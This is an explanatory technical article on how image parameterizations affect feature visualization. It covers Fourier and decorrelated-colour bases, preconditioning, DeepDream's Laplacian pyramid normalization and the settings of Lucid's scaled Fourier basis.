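# Fourier, decorrelated-colour and other image parameterizations in feature visualization

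## How an image is optimized, and why the choice of variables matters

Feature visualization is a family of methods for studying what a trained neural network responds to. A researcher chooses a part of the network, such as one unit or one class output, and a computer makes an image that gives that part a high value. The computer starts from random noise and changes the image in many small steps, each of which raises the value a little. Most of this work is on image classifiers, which take in a picture and return a score for each category in a fixed list.

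The computer can adjust any set of numbers, not just pixel values, as long as a fixed, differentiable rule turns them into an image. This rule is the parameterization. Even when the network and the quantity to maximize stay the same, the choice of parameterization can make the difference between a recognizable pattern and something close to static.

### Gradient ascent on pixels

Let x be the image, written as a list of pixel values, and let J(x) be the objective, the quantity to maximize. The classifiers in this literature are usually convolutional networks, which consist of layers of channels. Each channel applies one learned filter at every position of its input, producing a grid of activations. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made most of the images in *Feature Visualization* by maximizing a whole channel of the classifier GoogLeNet, so J(x) depends on the channel's activations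 at all positions. To visualize a class, they preferred to maximize its logit, the raw score before the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The standard explanation is that a class's probability can also rise because the evidence for other classes falls, although Olah and colleagues left open the possibility that softmax is simply hard to optimize through.

Training a network adjusts its weights to suit a set of images. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses, delivers the gradient ∇J(x), which holds for each pixel value the rate at which J rises when that value rises. Gradient ascent then repeats the step

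x ← x + η ∇J(x),

where η, the learning rate, scales the step. It would be simpler to search a collection of photographs for the ones that excite the channel most, but a photograph contains many things that merely accompany the cause of the activation. Optimization separates the two better, since it adds to the image only what raises J.

When Olah and colleagues optimized raw pixels, they got images full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns, even after carefully tuning the learning rate. The network still responds strongly to these images, so the optimization does achieve a high J. In long runs, some of what the unit detects in ordinary photographs appears, but the fine patterns dominate. They seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly, often invisibly, in a way that makes a network misclassify them.

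Part of the noise probably arises as the gradient travels back through the network. Strided convolutions, which apply their filter only at every second position or so, pass more gradient to some pixels than to their neighbours, which produces a checkerboard pattern. For a filter three pixels wide and a stride of two, *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) gives a factor of two along a line and four in the plane. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small window, may also contribute. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found clearly less fine-detail power in the gradients of the classifier ResNet50 after they replaced max pooling with average pooling.

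Researchers have tried many remedies. One is to penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step, but this also weakens genuine edges, which consist partly of fine detail. Another is to search only among images that a generative model trained on photographs can produce. The results look realistic, but it is hard to tell which parts reflect the classifier and which the generative model. A change of variables is a different kind of remedy because it can leave both J and the set of possible images unchanged. Understanding how it could still affect the result requires a few facts about images and their frequencies.

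### Frequency, magnitude and phase

The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, that is, of smooth light and dark stripes of various widths and orientations. For a grey image of N by N pixels with brightness x(a,b) at column a and row b, the coefficient of the wave with k cycles across the width and l cycles down the height is

X(k,l) = Σ x(a,b) e^(−2πi(ka + lb)/N), summed over all a and b.

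The inverse transform, a similar sum with the opposite sign in the exponent and a factor of 1/N², returns the image without loss. A wave's spatial frequency is its number of cycles per image width or per pixel. X(0,0) corresponds to the average brightness. The finest pattern a pixel grid can hold, at half a cycle per pixel, is a white stripe and a black stripe that are together two pixels wide (Fisher, Perkins, Walker and colleagues, 2003, *Fourier Transform*).

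Each coefficient is a complex number with a magnitude and a phase. Brayer's *Introduction to Fourier Transforms for Image Processing* describes the magnitude as how much of a frequency the image contains, and the phase as where its stripes lie. For example, a 4 by 4 image in which every row reads 2, 1, 0, 1 consists of an average brightness of 1 and a single wave with one cycle across the width. Its transform has X(0,0) = 16 and X(1,0) = X(3,0) = 8, and every other coefficient is zero. (Coefficients of real-valued images come in mirrored pairs, so X(3,0) adds no information beyond X(1,0).) If the stripes move sideways by half a cycle, every row reads 0, 1, 2, 1. X(0,0) is still 16, but X(1,0) and X(3,0) become −8. Their magnitude is still 8, while their phase has changed from 0 to π.

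Most of what people recognize in a photograph is in the phases of its Fourier transform. Fisher and colleagues rebuilt a picture from its magnitudes alone, and the result was corrupted beyond recognition. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) kept only the phases and obtained an image that often resembles a noisy version of the original with its coarse shading removed.

### What photographs have in common

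Photographs make up a tiny fraction of all possible images. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and the correlation weakens as the distance between them grows. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) shows this with pairs of pixels at three separations. It also cites a 1987 experiment in which Kersten asked people to fill in missing pixels in pictures with 16 grey levels. Each pixel could hold four bits of information, but Kersten estimated from the share of correct guesses that it held about 1.4.

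Suppose the correlation between two pixels depends only on their displacement from each other, not on where they lie in the image. Such a correlation acts as a convolution, which the Fourier transform turns into a separate multiplication at each frequency. The coefficients of different waves are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of each is the image's average power, or squared magnitude, at that frequency. Dividing each coefficient by the square root of its variance makes all the variances equal. This combination of decorrelating and equalizing is called whitening.

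In natural images, magnitude usually falls roughly as 1/f and power as 1/f², where f is spatial frequency. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, digitized six photographs of scenes in England and Greece without buildings or roads. On logarithmic axes, their magnitudes fell along lines with a slope of about −1. Field named the night sky and a field of grass as exceptions. Six photographs are a small sample, but many others have since measured the exponent for power, and Simoncelli and Olshausen report values typically near 2.

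It follows that every octave, a band running from some frequency f to 2f, holds about the same energy. In the two-dimensional plane of frequencies, a thin ring of radius ν and width dν has the area 2πν dν. With power c/ν², the energy in an octave is

∫ (c/ν²) · 2πν dν = 2πc ln 2, taken from ν = f to ν = 2f,

and f has dropped out. A higher octave contains more waves, each of them weaker, and the two effects cancel. Field also measured the energy per octave directly and found no band with consistently more than the others. He had a reason to expect this: a rough equality is what one gets if scenes have the same statistics from near and from far. An image of independent random pixels is very different. Its spectrum is flat, so each octave holds four times the energy of the octave below, and the finest detail swamps everything else.

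However, an image can have the same power spectrum as a photograph without looking like one. Simoncelli and Olshausen generated random noise with the frequency fall-off of natural images, and it has no edges or contours. A photograph still has visible edges after whitening. Edges depend on how the phases of many waves line up, and the power spectrum contains no phase information.

The colour channels of an image are also correlated, because stronger light on a surface raises a pixel's red, green and blue values together. A Fourier transform of each channel does not remove this correlation. Simoncelli and Olshausen review a 1998 study in which Ruderman and colleagues analysed foliage photographs in terms of the human eye's three types of cone cell, which respond to long (L), middle (M) and short (S) wavelengths. On a logarithmic scale, the uncorrelated axes were L+M+S, which is overall brightness,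 and two colour contrasts, L+M−2S and L−M.

### A change of variables is a preconditioner

Let z be the new variables, and suppose that the image depends on them linearly, x = Az, with a fixed matrix A. By the chain rule the gradient with respect to z is Aᵀ∇J(x), so a step of gradient ascent on z reads

z ← z + η Aᵀ∇J(x).

Multiplying both sides by A shows what happens to the image:

x ← x + η AAᵀ∇J(x).

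Ascent on z therefore moves the image along AAᵀ times the pixel gradient. A matrix that multiplies the gradient before each step is called a preconditioner. It is usually required to be positive definite, which guarantees that a small enough step still goes uphill. AAᵀ is positive definite whenever A can produce every image. Conversely, every positive definite matrix factors as AAᵀ for some A. Choosing linear variables is therefore equivalent to choosing a preconditioner, as Mordvintsev, Pezzotti, Schubert and colleagues (2018) state in words in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*.

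If A is invertible, the maxima of J stay where they were, because Aᵀ∇J(x) vanishes exactly where ∇J(x) does. Only the path the optimization takes and its speed in each direction change. Consider an "image" of two numbers, x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₂/10. Here AAᵀ has 1 and 1/100 on its diagonal. The 1/100 arises because the chain rule makes the gradient for z₂ ten times smaller than the gradient for x₂, and converting the step in z₂ back to x₂ shrinks it tenfold again.

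The Fourier transform by itself has no such effect. In *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, Fleet and Jepson (2005) write the transform of a signal of N values as a matrix F of cosines and sines and prove that FFᵀ equals N times the identity matrix. If A = F/√N, then AAᵀ is the identity. The scaled transform A therefore only rotates and reflects the axes, and gradient ascent on the Fourier coefficients matches gradient ascent on the pixels step for step. The results differ only if the coefficients are scaled unequally. If a factor s multiplies the coefficients of some frequency, ascent multiplies that frequency's component of the pixel gradient by s². The scaled Fourier basis of 2017 uses factors that decrease with frequency, in keeping with the 1/f spectrum.

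When the image depends nonlinearly on z, the same reasoning holds for small steps, with the matrix of derivatives in place of A. The preconditioner then changes as the image changes.

Feature visualization seldom uses plain gradient ascent. Adam, a common replacement, gives every variable its own step size. It divides a running average of each variable's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so a variable with consistently small gradients moves about as fast as one with consistently large gradients. The exact identity therefore no longer holds. In the example with two numbers, Adam cancels the tenfold reduction from the chain rule and leaves only the reduction from converting the variables back to the image. Rotating the axes has no effect under plain ascent, but it matters under Adam because it changes which numbers get their own step sizes. Olah and colleagues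 ran Adam for 2560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, so AAᵀ is only an approximate guide to their images.

*Feature Visualization* also uses transformation robustness. Before each step, the program randomly shifts, scales, rotates or crops the image, so only patterns that excite the unit despite these changes keep growing. A checkerboard of single pixels turns into its own negative when it moves by one pixel, so a step that strengthens it at one offset tends to weaken it at another. Odena and colleagues saw this kind of artifact weaken in DeepDream, an early image-optimization method from Google, when they applied the network at a different position in each step. The settings in *Feature Visualization* are mild: 16 pixels of padding, a shift of up to 16 pixels, scaling by up to 5 percent, rotation by up to 5 degrees, another shift of up to 8 pixels, and a final crop. Transformation robustness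 changes the objective to an average over transformed copies but does not change the variables. Most images in the article combine it with a change of variables, so their quality does not show the effect of the change of variables alone.

### Four effects of parameterization

Mordvintsev and colleagues give four reasons why changing the variables can alter the result even though the objective is the same. The most familiar is easier optimization. A suitable preconditioner speeds up ascent in directions where it is slow on pixels, so the same number of steps makes more progress.

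Changing the variables also changes the basins of attraction. The objective has many local maxima, and the starting points from which the optimizer reaches a given maximum form its basin. A change of variables can enlarge some basins and shrink others, making a random start more likely to end in one kind of image than another. This effect is hard to distinguish from easier optimization, because Olah and colleagues found that their ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, and an image produced before the optimizer converges gives little evidence of which maximum it would reach.

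Some parameterizations cannot produce every image, so the optimizer looks for the best image among those they can produce. This constraint can be as simple as a black border. An invertible matrix A never adds a constraint, but a matrix with fewer columns than rows always does. A small neural network that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates also adds one, although it is less obvious which images it excludes.

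The variables can also describe something other than a flat image, such as the texture of a 3D object. A renderer turns the textured object into an image for the network, and the gradient passes back through the renderer to the texture. No single view shows the whole object, so each step uses a new random viewpoint, and the texture has to excite the unit from all sides.

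## DeepDream: boosting the coarse part of the gradient

The first attempts to favour coarse detail kept pixels as the variables and altered the gradient, or the image itself, between steps. In 2016 Alexander Mordvintsev at Google wrote the version that led to the Fourier parameterization, and a year later Chris Olah recast that version as a change of basis.

This work grew out of DeepDream. In *Inceptionism* (June 2015), Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka started from random noise and adjusted the image towards a class such as banana. This worked poorly until they required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. They also started from photographs and amplified whatever a chosen layer already detected, so that a cloud that looked a little like a bird turned into a detailed bird.

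### Drawing at several sizes

Two weeks later they announced the release of their code in a second post, *DeepDream* (2015). The notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, shrinks a photograph three times by a factor of 1.4, so a photograph 1024 pixels wide yields four sizes, with widths of 1024 and about 730, 520 and 370 pixels. The program takes ten steps of gradient ascent on the smallest version and then subtracts the shrunken photograph, leaving only what the ascent added. It enlarges this difference, adds it to the photograph at the next size, takes ten more steps there, and continues up to full size. Before each step it shifts the image randomly by up to 32 pixels, and it divides the gradient by its mean absolute value to keep the step length steady.

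The ascent starts on a small version of the image so that it produces large patterns. Pedersen explains in *TensorFlow Tutorial #14* that the classifier learned from images perhaps 200 to 300 pixels across, so the ascent produces many small patterns on a much larger image. A pattern that forms on the smallest version ends up 2.7 times as wide, and the steps at larger sizes add detail to it.

### Blurring the image and blurring the gradient

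Audun Øygard was making images of single classes in the same year. The timeline in *Feature Visualization* credits him with introducing "gradient blurring", but his own account and code describe a different method. In *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016), Øygard writes that he blurs between steps with a gradually narrowing blur, which he calls equivalent to a smoothness prior (a built-in preference for images whose neighbouring pixels are similar). His notebook *deepdraw mixing classes* contains the code for the gorilla with a French horn shown in *Drawing with GoogLeNet* (2015). The code adds the gradient to the image and then applies a Gaussian blur to the image rather than the gradient. The width of the blur falls from 2.5 pixels to about 0.3 over 500 steps. At 2.5 pixels, a single blur leaves 29 percent of a wave ten pixels long. At 0.3 pixels, it removes only 2 or 3 percent of even the finest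 stripes.

Blurring the image and blurring the gradient have quite different effects. Let a be the strength of some wave in the image, g its strength in the gradient, and b the fraction of the wave that survives a blur. The two methods repeat the steps

a ← b(a + ηg), if the program blurs the image, and

a ← a + ηbg, if it blurs the gradient.

Suppose that g stays constant. With image blurring, each step also blurs what earlier steps added, so a levels off at ηgb/(1 − b). With gradient blurring, a keeps growing. For example, compare a fine wave with b = 0.5 and a coarse one with b = 0.99. After 100 steps, the coarse wave is about 63 times as strong as the fine one with image blurring, but only twice as strong with gradient blurring. *Feature Visualization* likewise notes that methods that reduce high frequencies in the gradient still let them form in the image when the gradient consistently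 pushes toward them, so it is unclear whether such methods are regularizers at all.

By this standard Øygard's method was a regularizer. Mike Tyka's *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (2016) lists Øygard and Kyle McDonald among the first to use blurs as image regularizers. Tyka replaced the blur with a bilateral filter, which removes noise but preserves edges.

Pedersen's tutorial does blur the gradient. Before each step, his program adds together three copies of the gradient, each blurred by a different amount. The main width grows from 0.5 to 4.1 pixels over ten steps, whereas Øygard's blur narrows. Pedersen gives no reason beyond the smooth images that result. His program first scales the gradient to a standard deviation of 1, so the sum of three unblurred copies would have a standard deviation of 3. In the log of one run, the blurred sum at the tenth step has a standard deviation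 of about 0.075. Almost all of that gradient was therefore fine detail or differences between colours, which his blur also averages out.

### Laplacian pyramid gradient normalization

Mordvintsev published his method in a 2016 notebook, which survives in full as a copy, izgzhen's *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow* (2018). The notebook maximizes the mean activation of one GoogLeNet channel, starting from a 224 × 224 pixel grey image with a little noise. It first uses plain gradient ascent, then gradient ascent at several image sizes. Mordvintsev writes that the second approach looks better, but that the images still consist mostly of high frequencies.

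He considers adding a smoothness prior to the objective, which would in effect blur the image a little at every step and suppress the high frequencies until the low ones caught up. This would take more steps, so he proposes boosting the low frequencies of the gradient instead.

To do this, the program splits the gradient into frequency bands with a Laplacian pyramid, a standard way of storing an image as a small blurred copy plus the detail to add at each larger size. The blur comes from the five numbers [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]. Multiplying every pair of them gives a 5×5 grid of weights, with 36 in the centre and 1 in each corner. The weights sum to 256, so the program divides by 256 to preserve the average brightness. The result is close to a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel. The program blurs each colour channel separately.

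One split of the gradient g takes two lines of code:

lo = blur(g), keeping every second pixel in each direction,

hi = g − enlarge(lo).

The enlarging step spreads the pixels of lo over the full-size grid with the same kernel. Only one position in four receives a value from lo, so the program multiplies the kernel by 4 to restore the original brightness. Subtracting the enlarged copy from the original leaves the fine detail, hi.

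The program then splits lo in the same way, and continues until it has made four splits. For a gradient 224 pixels wide, this yields five bands: four detail bands on grids 224, 112, 56 and 28 pixels wide, and a blurred remainder 14 pixels wide. The boundaries between bands are soft. The enlarged copy keeps about half the strength of a wave eight pixels long, so the finest band holds roughly the waves between two and eight pixels. The next three bands each cover about one octave, up to waves of about 64 pixels, and the remainder holds the longer waves.

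Next comes the normalization. For each band G, the program computes the root-mean-square value

r = √(mean of G²),

taken over all positions and all three colours, and replaces G with G/r. (A floor of 10⁻¹⁰ on r prevents division by zero.) Every band now has a root-mean-square value of 1. If the five values were 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 from fine to coarse, the division makes the coarsest band 16 times stronger relative to the finest.

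Finally, the program recombines the bands. It enlarges the 14-pixel remainder, adds the next detail band, enlarges the sum, and so on up to full size. Without the normalization, this would return the original gradient exactly, because each hi is what remains after subtracting the enlarged copy. The program adds the recombined gradient to the image with a step size of 1.

It takes ten such steps at each of three sizes, 224, 313 and 438 pixels wide, a factor of 1.4 apart. All 30 steps take a few seconds on a graphics processor. Mordvintsev's evidence that the method helps is how the resulting images look for a few channels. The notebook argues that the smoothness prior needs more steps, but does not run the prior for comparison.

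### Equal bands and the 1/f spectrum

Dividing each band by its root-mean-square value gives the steps roughly the spectrum of a photograph, though the notebook does not mention this. As the previous section showed, a 1/f magnitude spectrum gives every octave the same energy. Conversely, if every octave has the same energy and the waves within each octave share it about evenly, the magnitudes roughly follow 1/f.

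The Fourier components of an image lie on a grid of whole numbers (k,l), with one component per unit of area. The octave from f to 2f cycles per image width is a ring with the area

π(2f)² − πf² = 3πf²,

so it contains about 3πf² components. Between 8 and 16 cycles there are about 600, and between 16 and 32 about 2400. If the whole octave has energy E, each component has on average the power E/(3πf²). Its magnitude is the square root of this,

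√(E/3π) · 1/f.

Each octave up has four times as many components, so each gets a quarter of the power and half the magnitude.

Normalization gives the bands about equal energy. The coarse bands have fewer pixels, but enlarging them spreads their values over the full image at nearly the same strength. The result still matches 1/f only roughly, because the finest band spans two octaves but gets only one band's share of the energy. The program also divides each band by a single number, which leaves the gradient's slope within that band unchanged.

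The division strengthens whichever bands of the gradient are weak, whether coarse or fine. The step tends toward a 1/f spectrum because the bands are an octave wide. If every Fourier component had its own band, all magnitudes would be equal, and the step would have the flat spectrum of white noise.

### Growing the image is a separate technique

Mordvintsev's code uses the word "octave" for each image size, although successive sizes differ by a factor of only 1.4, or about half an octave. The word is also used for normalizing the gradient, so it is easy to confuse that step with enlarging the image.

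A unit in a convolutional network responds to a patch with a fixed width in pixels. A pattern that fills such a patch in the 224-pixel image is nearly twice as wide in the 438-pixel image, so the same unit covers only part of it. The ascent at the larger size therefore starts from a coarse layout that it would be unlikely to find from noise, and adds smaller patterns to it. However, enlarging the image does not change the gradient's spectrum within each size. It widens old noise, so that two-pixel stripes become 2.8 pixels wide, but the next ten steps add new noise at the finest scale.

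Normalization works at a single image size. It changes how fast coarse waves change relative to fine ones in every step, without changing the objective. A program can use normalization or image growth alone. The notebook's second version grows the image without normalizing the bands, and the high frequencies still dominate. A later walk-through of the same code, *Neural synthesis, feature visualization, and DeepDream notes*, reports the same problem after 50 or 60 steps at each size.

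TensorFlow's *DeepDream*, a later official tutorial, kept only the gradual enlargement of the image. It uses five sizes, each 1.3 times the previous one, and divides the whole gradient by its standard deviation, which sets the step length but doesn't change the balance between frequencies. To reduce noise, the tutorial suggests penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, the kind of remedy Mordvintsev had set out to avoid.

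### The 2017 reinterpretation

According to the list of contributions in *Feature Visualization*, Mordvintsev found that normalizing the frequencies of the gradient had a radical effect on the images. Olah then reframed this normalization as adaptive gradient descent in a different basis.

Gradient blurring is the simpler case. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix, which makes the blur a preconditioner. Finding the matching variables requires a matrix A for which AAᵀ is the blur. When two Gaussian blurs are applied in succession, the squares of their widths add, so a blur of width σ is the same as two blurs of width σ/√2, and A can be one of these. Ascent on pixels with a gradient blurred by σ therefore takes the same steps as ordinary ascent on variables z, where the image is z blurred by σ/√2. A fine wave in z barely shows in the image, so the optimizer has to move z a long way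 to produce a visible one. *Feature Visualization* describes this as stretching the high-frequency dimensions.

Laplacian pyramid normalization does not correspond to any fixed matrix, because the divisors r depend on the gradient at each step. Olah and colleagues call it a kind of adaptive learning rate in the same stretched space. It resembles Adam in this respect, but it uses one divisor per band rather than one per variable, and it computes each divisor from the current gradient alone instead of averaging over recent steps. The steps also never shrink, because the division scales every band back to full strength even close to a maximum, where the gradient is tiny. With a fixed step size, the image therefore cannot settle.

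In this view, the normalization both adapts how fast each band changes to the current gradient and imposes a spectrum that falls with frequency. The scaled Fourier basis of 2017 separates these effects by building the fall-off into the variables and leaving the adaptation to Adam.

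## The scaled Fourier basis of 2017

In the scaled Fourier basis, the optimizer adjusts one complex number for each wave in the image. The program multiplies each number by a factor that falls with frequency, then draws the image. The same change to a number therefore affects a coarse wave much more than a fine one. Olah and colleagues made most of their images this way and released the code in Lucid, a TensorFlow library. Lucid is no longer developed (the software index ecosyste.ms dates its last change to February 2023), but Lucent, its PyTorch successor, uses the same basis by default.

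### From random numbers to an image

Let w and h be the width and height of the image in pixels. A wave with k cycles across the width and l cycles down the height has the frequency

f = √((k/w)² + (l/h)²)

in cycles per pixel. The steps below follow the code that ryanholbrook (2021), in *Optimization Visualization*, adapted from Lucid. The PyTorch library visual has the same formula and the same default values.

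1. For each wave and each of three colour channels, draw a real part and an imaginary part from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. These numbers are the variables z.
2. Multiply each complex number by s(f) = √(wh) / max(f, 1/max(w,h))^p. The exponent p is the decay power, which is 1 by default.
3. Apply the inverse Fourier transform, which gives one real number per pixel and channel.
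4. Divide by 4.
5. Multiply the three numbers at each pixel by a fixed matrix that converts decorrelated colours to red, green and blue.
6. Apply the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which maps any number u to a value between 0 and 1.

The program draws z once. At each iteration of the optimization, it repeats steps 2 to 6, randomly transforms the image, feeds it to the network, and propagates the gradient back through all these operations to z.

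The maximum in step 2 prevents a division by zero for the average brightness, which has frequency 0. The average brightness gets the same factor as a wave with a single cycle along the longer side. The factor √(wh) partly offsets the inverse transform, which divides by wh, so the contrast of the starting image hardly depends on its size. After step 4, the values have a standard deviation of about 0.017 in a square image 64 pixels wide and about 0.021 in one 512 pixels wide. The constant 4 lowers the contrast of all waves equally.

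The sigmoid keeps pixel values in the valid range, but it makes the parameterization nonlinear. Its slope is 1/4 at mid-grey and close to 0 near black and white, so very dark and very bright pixels hardly change. The sigmoid can also create sharp edges even when the optimizer adjusts only one low frequency. If that coarse wave grows strong enough, it becomes broad bands of near-black and near-white with abrupt boundaries.

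### Why the waves are uncorrelated

*Feature Visualization* suggests, as a first guess, a preconditioner that decorrelates and whitens the data. The Fourier basis does the decorrelating, as noted earlier, whenever the image statistics are the same at every position. The proof is short. Take one row of N pixels with mean zero, and suppose that the expected product of two pixels depends only on the distance d between them:

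E[x(a) x(a+d)] = C(d).

Suppose also that the row wraps around, so that the last pixel is next to the first. If * marks the complex conjugate, the correlation between the coefficients of two waves is

E[X(k) X(l)*] = Σ C(d) e^(2πild/N) · Σ e^(−2πi(k−l)a/N),

where the sum on the left runs over all distances d and the sum on the right over all positions a. The sum over positions adds up N points spread evenly around a circle. They cancel unless k = l, when every point is 1 and the sum is N. The coefficients of different waves are therefore uncorrelated whatever C is. The same argument works in two dimensions.

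C affects the variance of each coefficient, and hence the scaling that whitening requires. In photographs, coefficient magnitudes fall roughly as 1/f, where f is the spatial frequency, so multiplying each coefficient by f gives variables z of about equal variance. The program does the reverse, dividing z by f to obtain the coefficients. Olah and colleagues measured the correlation between colours in the training images, but assumed a 1/f spectrum for the frequency scaling.

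The derivation shows only that the coefficients are uncorrelated. *Feature Visualization* calls them independent, which is too strong because the edges in photographs depend on many phases lining up. The derivation's two assumptions are also only roughly true of photographs, since the left edge of a scene does not continue at the right edge and the sky is usually at the top.

### The numbers for a 224 by 224 image

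GoogLeNet and many other classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels. For this size √(wh) is 224 for every wave, so only the other part of s(f) distinguishes between them. With a decay power of 1, it has these values:

| Wave | Frequency f | Factor 1/max(f, 1/224) | Factor squared, relative to the coarsest wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 0 | 224 | 1 |
| 1 cycle across the width | 0.0045 | 224 | 1 |
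| 8 cycles, each 28 pixels long | 0.036 | 28 | 1/64 |
| 56 cycles, each 4 pixels long | 0.25 | 4 | 1/3136 |
| 112 cycles, each 2 pixels long | 0.5 | 2 | 1/12,544 |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1/25,088 |

The factor falls from 224 at the lowest frequency to 2 at the horizontal limit of 0.5 cycles per pixel, a ratio of 112. The preconditioner of plain gradient ascent squares this ratio to 12,544, while under Adam the ratio stays closer to 112.

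The ratio is half the image's width in pixels. It is 32 for an image 64 pixels wide and 256 for one 512 pixels wide, so the same default settings favour coarse waves more strongly in larger images.

This parameterization can still represent any image. The coefficients of a real-valued image come in mirrored pairs, so the program stores only about half of them, in a grid of 224 rows and 113 columns. Each coefficient has a real and an imaginary part, which makes 224 × 113 × 2 = 50,624 variables per colour channel, compared with 50,176 pixels. The extra 448 variables come from the columns for 0 and 112 cycles across the width, which still contain both members of each mirrored pair.

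Every grid of pixel values has Fourier coefficients, and since s(f) is never zero, some z produces them. The colour matrix is invertible, and the sigmoid excludes only values of exactly 0 and 1. The optimizer can therefore still produce the static it produces when it optimizes pixels directly, but to get the same contrast it has to move the variables for fine waves about a hundred times as far as those for the coarsest.

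### The scaling also changes the starting image

All the variables start with the same standard deviation, so the magnitudes of the waves in the image fall as 1/f. This makes the starting image a cloudy pattern rather than static. In a 224-pixel image, waves 28 pixels or longer hold nearly half of the variation in brightness, compared with 0.4 percent in noise made of independent pixels. The pattern is too faint to see because its standard deviation after the sigmoid is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

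Switching from Fourier variables to pixels in these libraries therefore changes both the preconditioner and the starting image. The starting image also differs among the pixel versions. Lucent draws pixels from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, visual uses a standard deviation of 1, and ryanholbrook draws uniformly between 0 and 1.

How much this matters depends on the contrast of the noise. Adam's first step changes every variable by about the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.05 it moves each pixel by five times the standard deviation of Lucent's starting noise. The noise still influences the direction of the ascent, but it soon makes up little of the image. With a standard deviation of 1, a pixel needs about 20 steps in the same direction to move by one standard deviation. A pixel that the gradient does not push consistently may keep its original value to the end,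 so some of the static in the final image could be left over from the starting noise.

It would be easy to remove this difference by starting both runs from the same image, since any image can be written in either set of variables.

### The published recipe and the comparison with pixels

For most images in *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues combined this basis with the 2,560 steps of Adam and the mild random transformations described earlier. One of the article's two comparisons between the basis and pixels shows three directions of steepest descent for the same objective. They differ because the steepest direction depends on how the size of a step is measured. The ordinary gradient is the steepest direction when the sum of the squared pixel changes is limited. Limiting the largest change to any single pixel instead gives a direction with more fine detail, and measuring the step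 in the decorrelated space gives one with less.

The other comparison shows snapshots of whole optimizations, from the first step to step 2048. Optimizing pixels directly for the chosen GoogLeNet channel produces the familiar noise. Optimizing in the decorrelated space produces very different images, which Olah and colleagues judge to be much better and note develop faster. Adding the random transformations improves them further. Even without any other regularizers, the change of variables seems to reduce the fine patterns.

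This evidence comes from looking at pictures, and the paper warns that a really fair comparison is hard because of the hyperparameters, the settings that the experimenter chooses. For example, at a learning rate of 0.05, Adam's first step on pixels changes every value by about 0.05 before the colour matrix and the sigmoid. In the Fourier basis, it changes the real and imaginary parts of every coefficient by about 0.05. For a 224-pixel image, the root-mean-square change in the values is then about 0.10, and nearly half of its energy is in waves 28 pixels or longer. The same learning rate therefore gives a step that is about twice as large and different in character. Tuning the rate separately for each basis would be fairer, but would require a measure of which image is best. The decorrelated space also changes both the colour and spatial axes, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

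The number of steps is another such setting. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), a study of how reliable feature visualizations are, used Lucent's default parameterization at 224 pixels and usually ran 512 steps. It used only 6 or 32 steps for three of the six visualizations in its opening figure, because longer runs gave similar but oversaturated images. The study found no principled way to choose the number of steps and chose it by visual appearance.

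The scaled Fourier basis has also been tested outside feature visualization, in style transfer, which optimizes an image to combine the content of one picture with the style of another, as measured by a classifier's activations. Style transfer had worked well almost exclusively with the VGG family of classifiers. Mordvintsev and colleagues suspected that this was partly because of checkerboard patterns in the gradients of other models. In *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, they optimized the image in a scaled Fourier basis instead of pixels and got appealing results from a model that had not produced them before. They also applied transformation robustness, which many implementations of style transfer lack, so a comparison with those implementations would not isolate the effect of the basis.

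### What the decay power does

The decay power p sets how steeply the factor falls as frequency rises. At p = 0 every wave has the same factor, so the starting image is white noise and plain gradient ascent takes the same steps as it would on pixels, apart from their length. At p = 0.5, the factor at the lowest frequency of a 224-pixel image is about 10.6 times the factor at the horizontal limit, or 112 times once both are squared. At p = 2 the ratio is 12,544, or about 157 million once squared, and the finest waves barely change under plain ascent.

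Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, use the same falling factor with an adjustable exponent, where larger exponents suppress high frequencies more strongly and produce smoother images. They study classifiers secretly trained to assign images from an undeclared class to one of the known classes. To see what the hidden class looks like, they optimize an input that the classifier confidently assigns to a known class, but whose internal features are unlike those of any known class. Optimizing pixels directly often produced fine artifacts that were hard to interpret, so they optimized Fourier variables instead, with the same objective.

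In tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, the generated images often showed crosses resembling a plane's body and wings when the hidden class was airplanes, and green textures when it was frogs. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so an exponent of 1 scales the lowest frequency just 16 times as much as the highest horizontal frequency.

Changing p in Lucid's formula also changes the image's contrast. The factor for the lowest frequency of a 224-pixel image rises from 224 at p = 1 to 50,176 at p = 2. If the variables still start with a standard deviation of 0.01, that of the values before the colour matrix rises from about 0.02 to about 1.8. Adam's steps grow in the same proportion, and at a learning rate of 0.05 a single step is enough to drive much of the image close to black or white. Comparing decay powers with all other settings fixed therefore also means comparing contrasts and effective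 learning rates. Dividing s(f) by its value at the lowest frequency would keep the scale of the coarsest waves the same, so that p changed only the slope.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

The Fourier approach is still common, although many users have modified it. *VITAL* (2025) includes it as a baseline for a newer method. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applies it to a model of the human brain, with decorrelated colours, a sigmoid and 3,000 steps.

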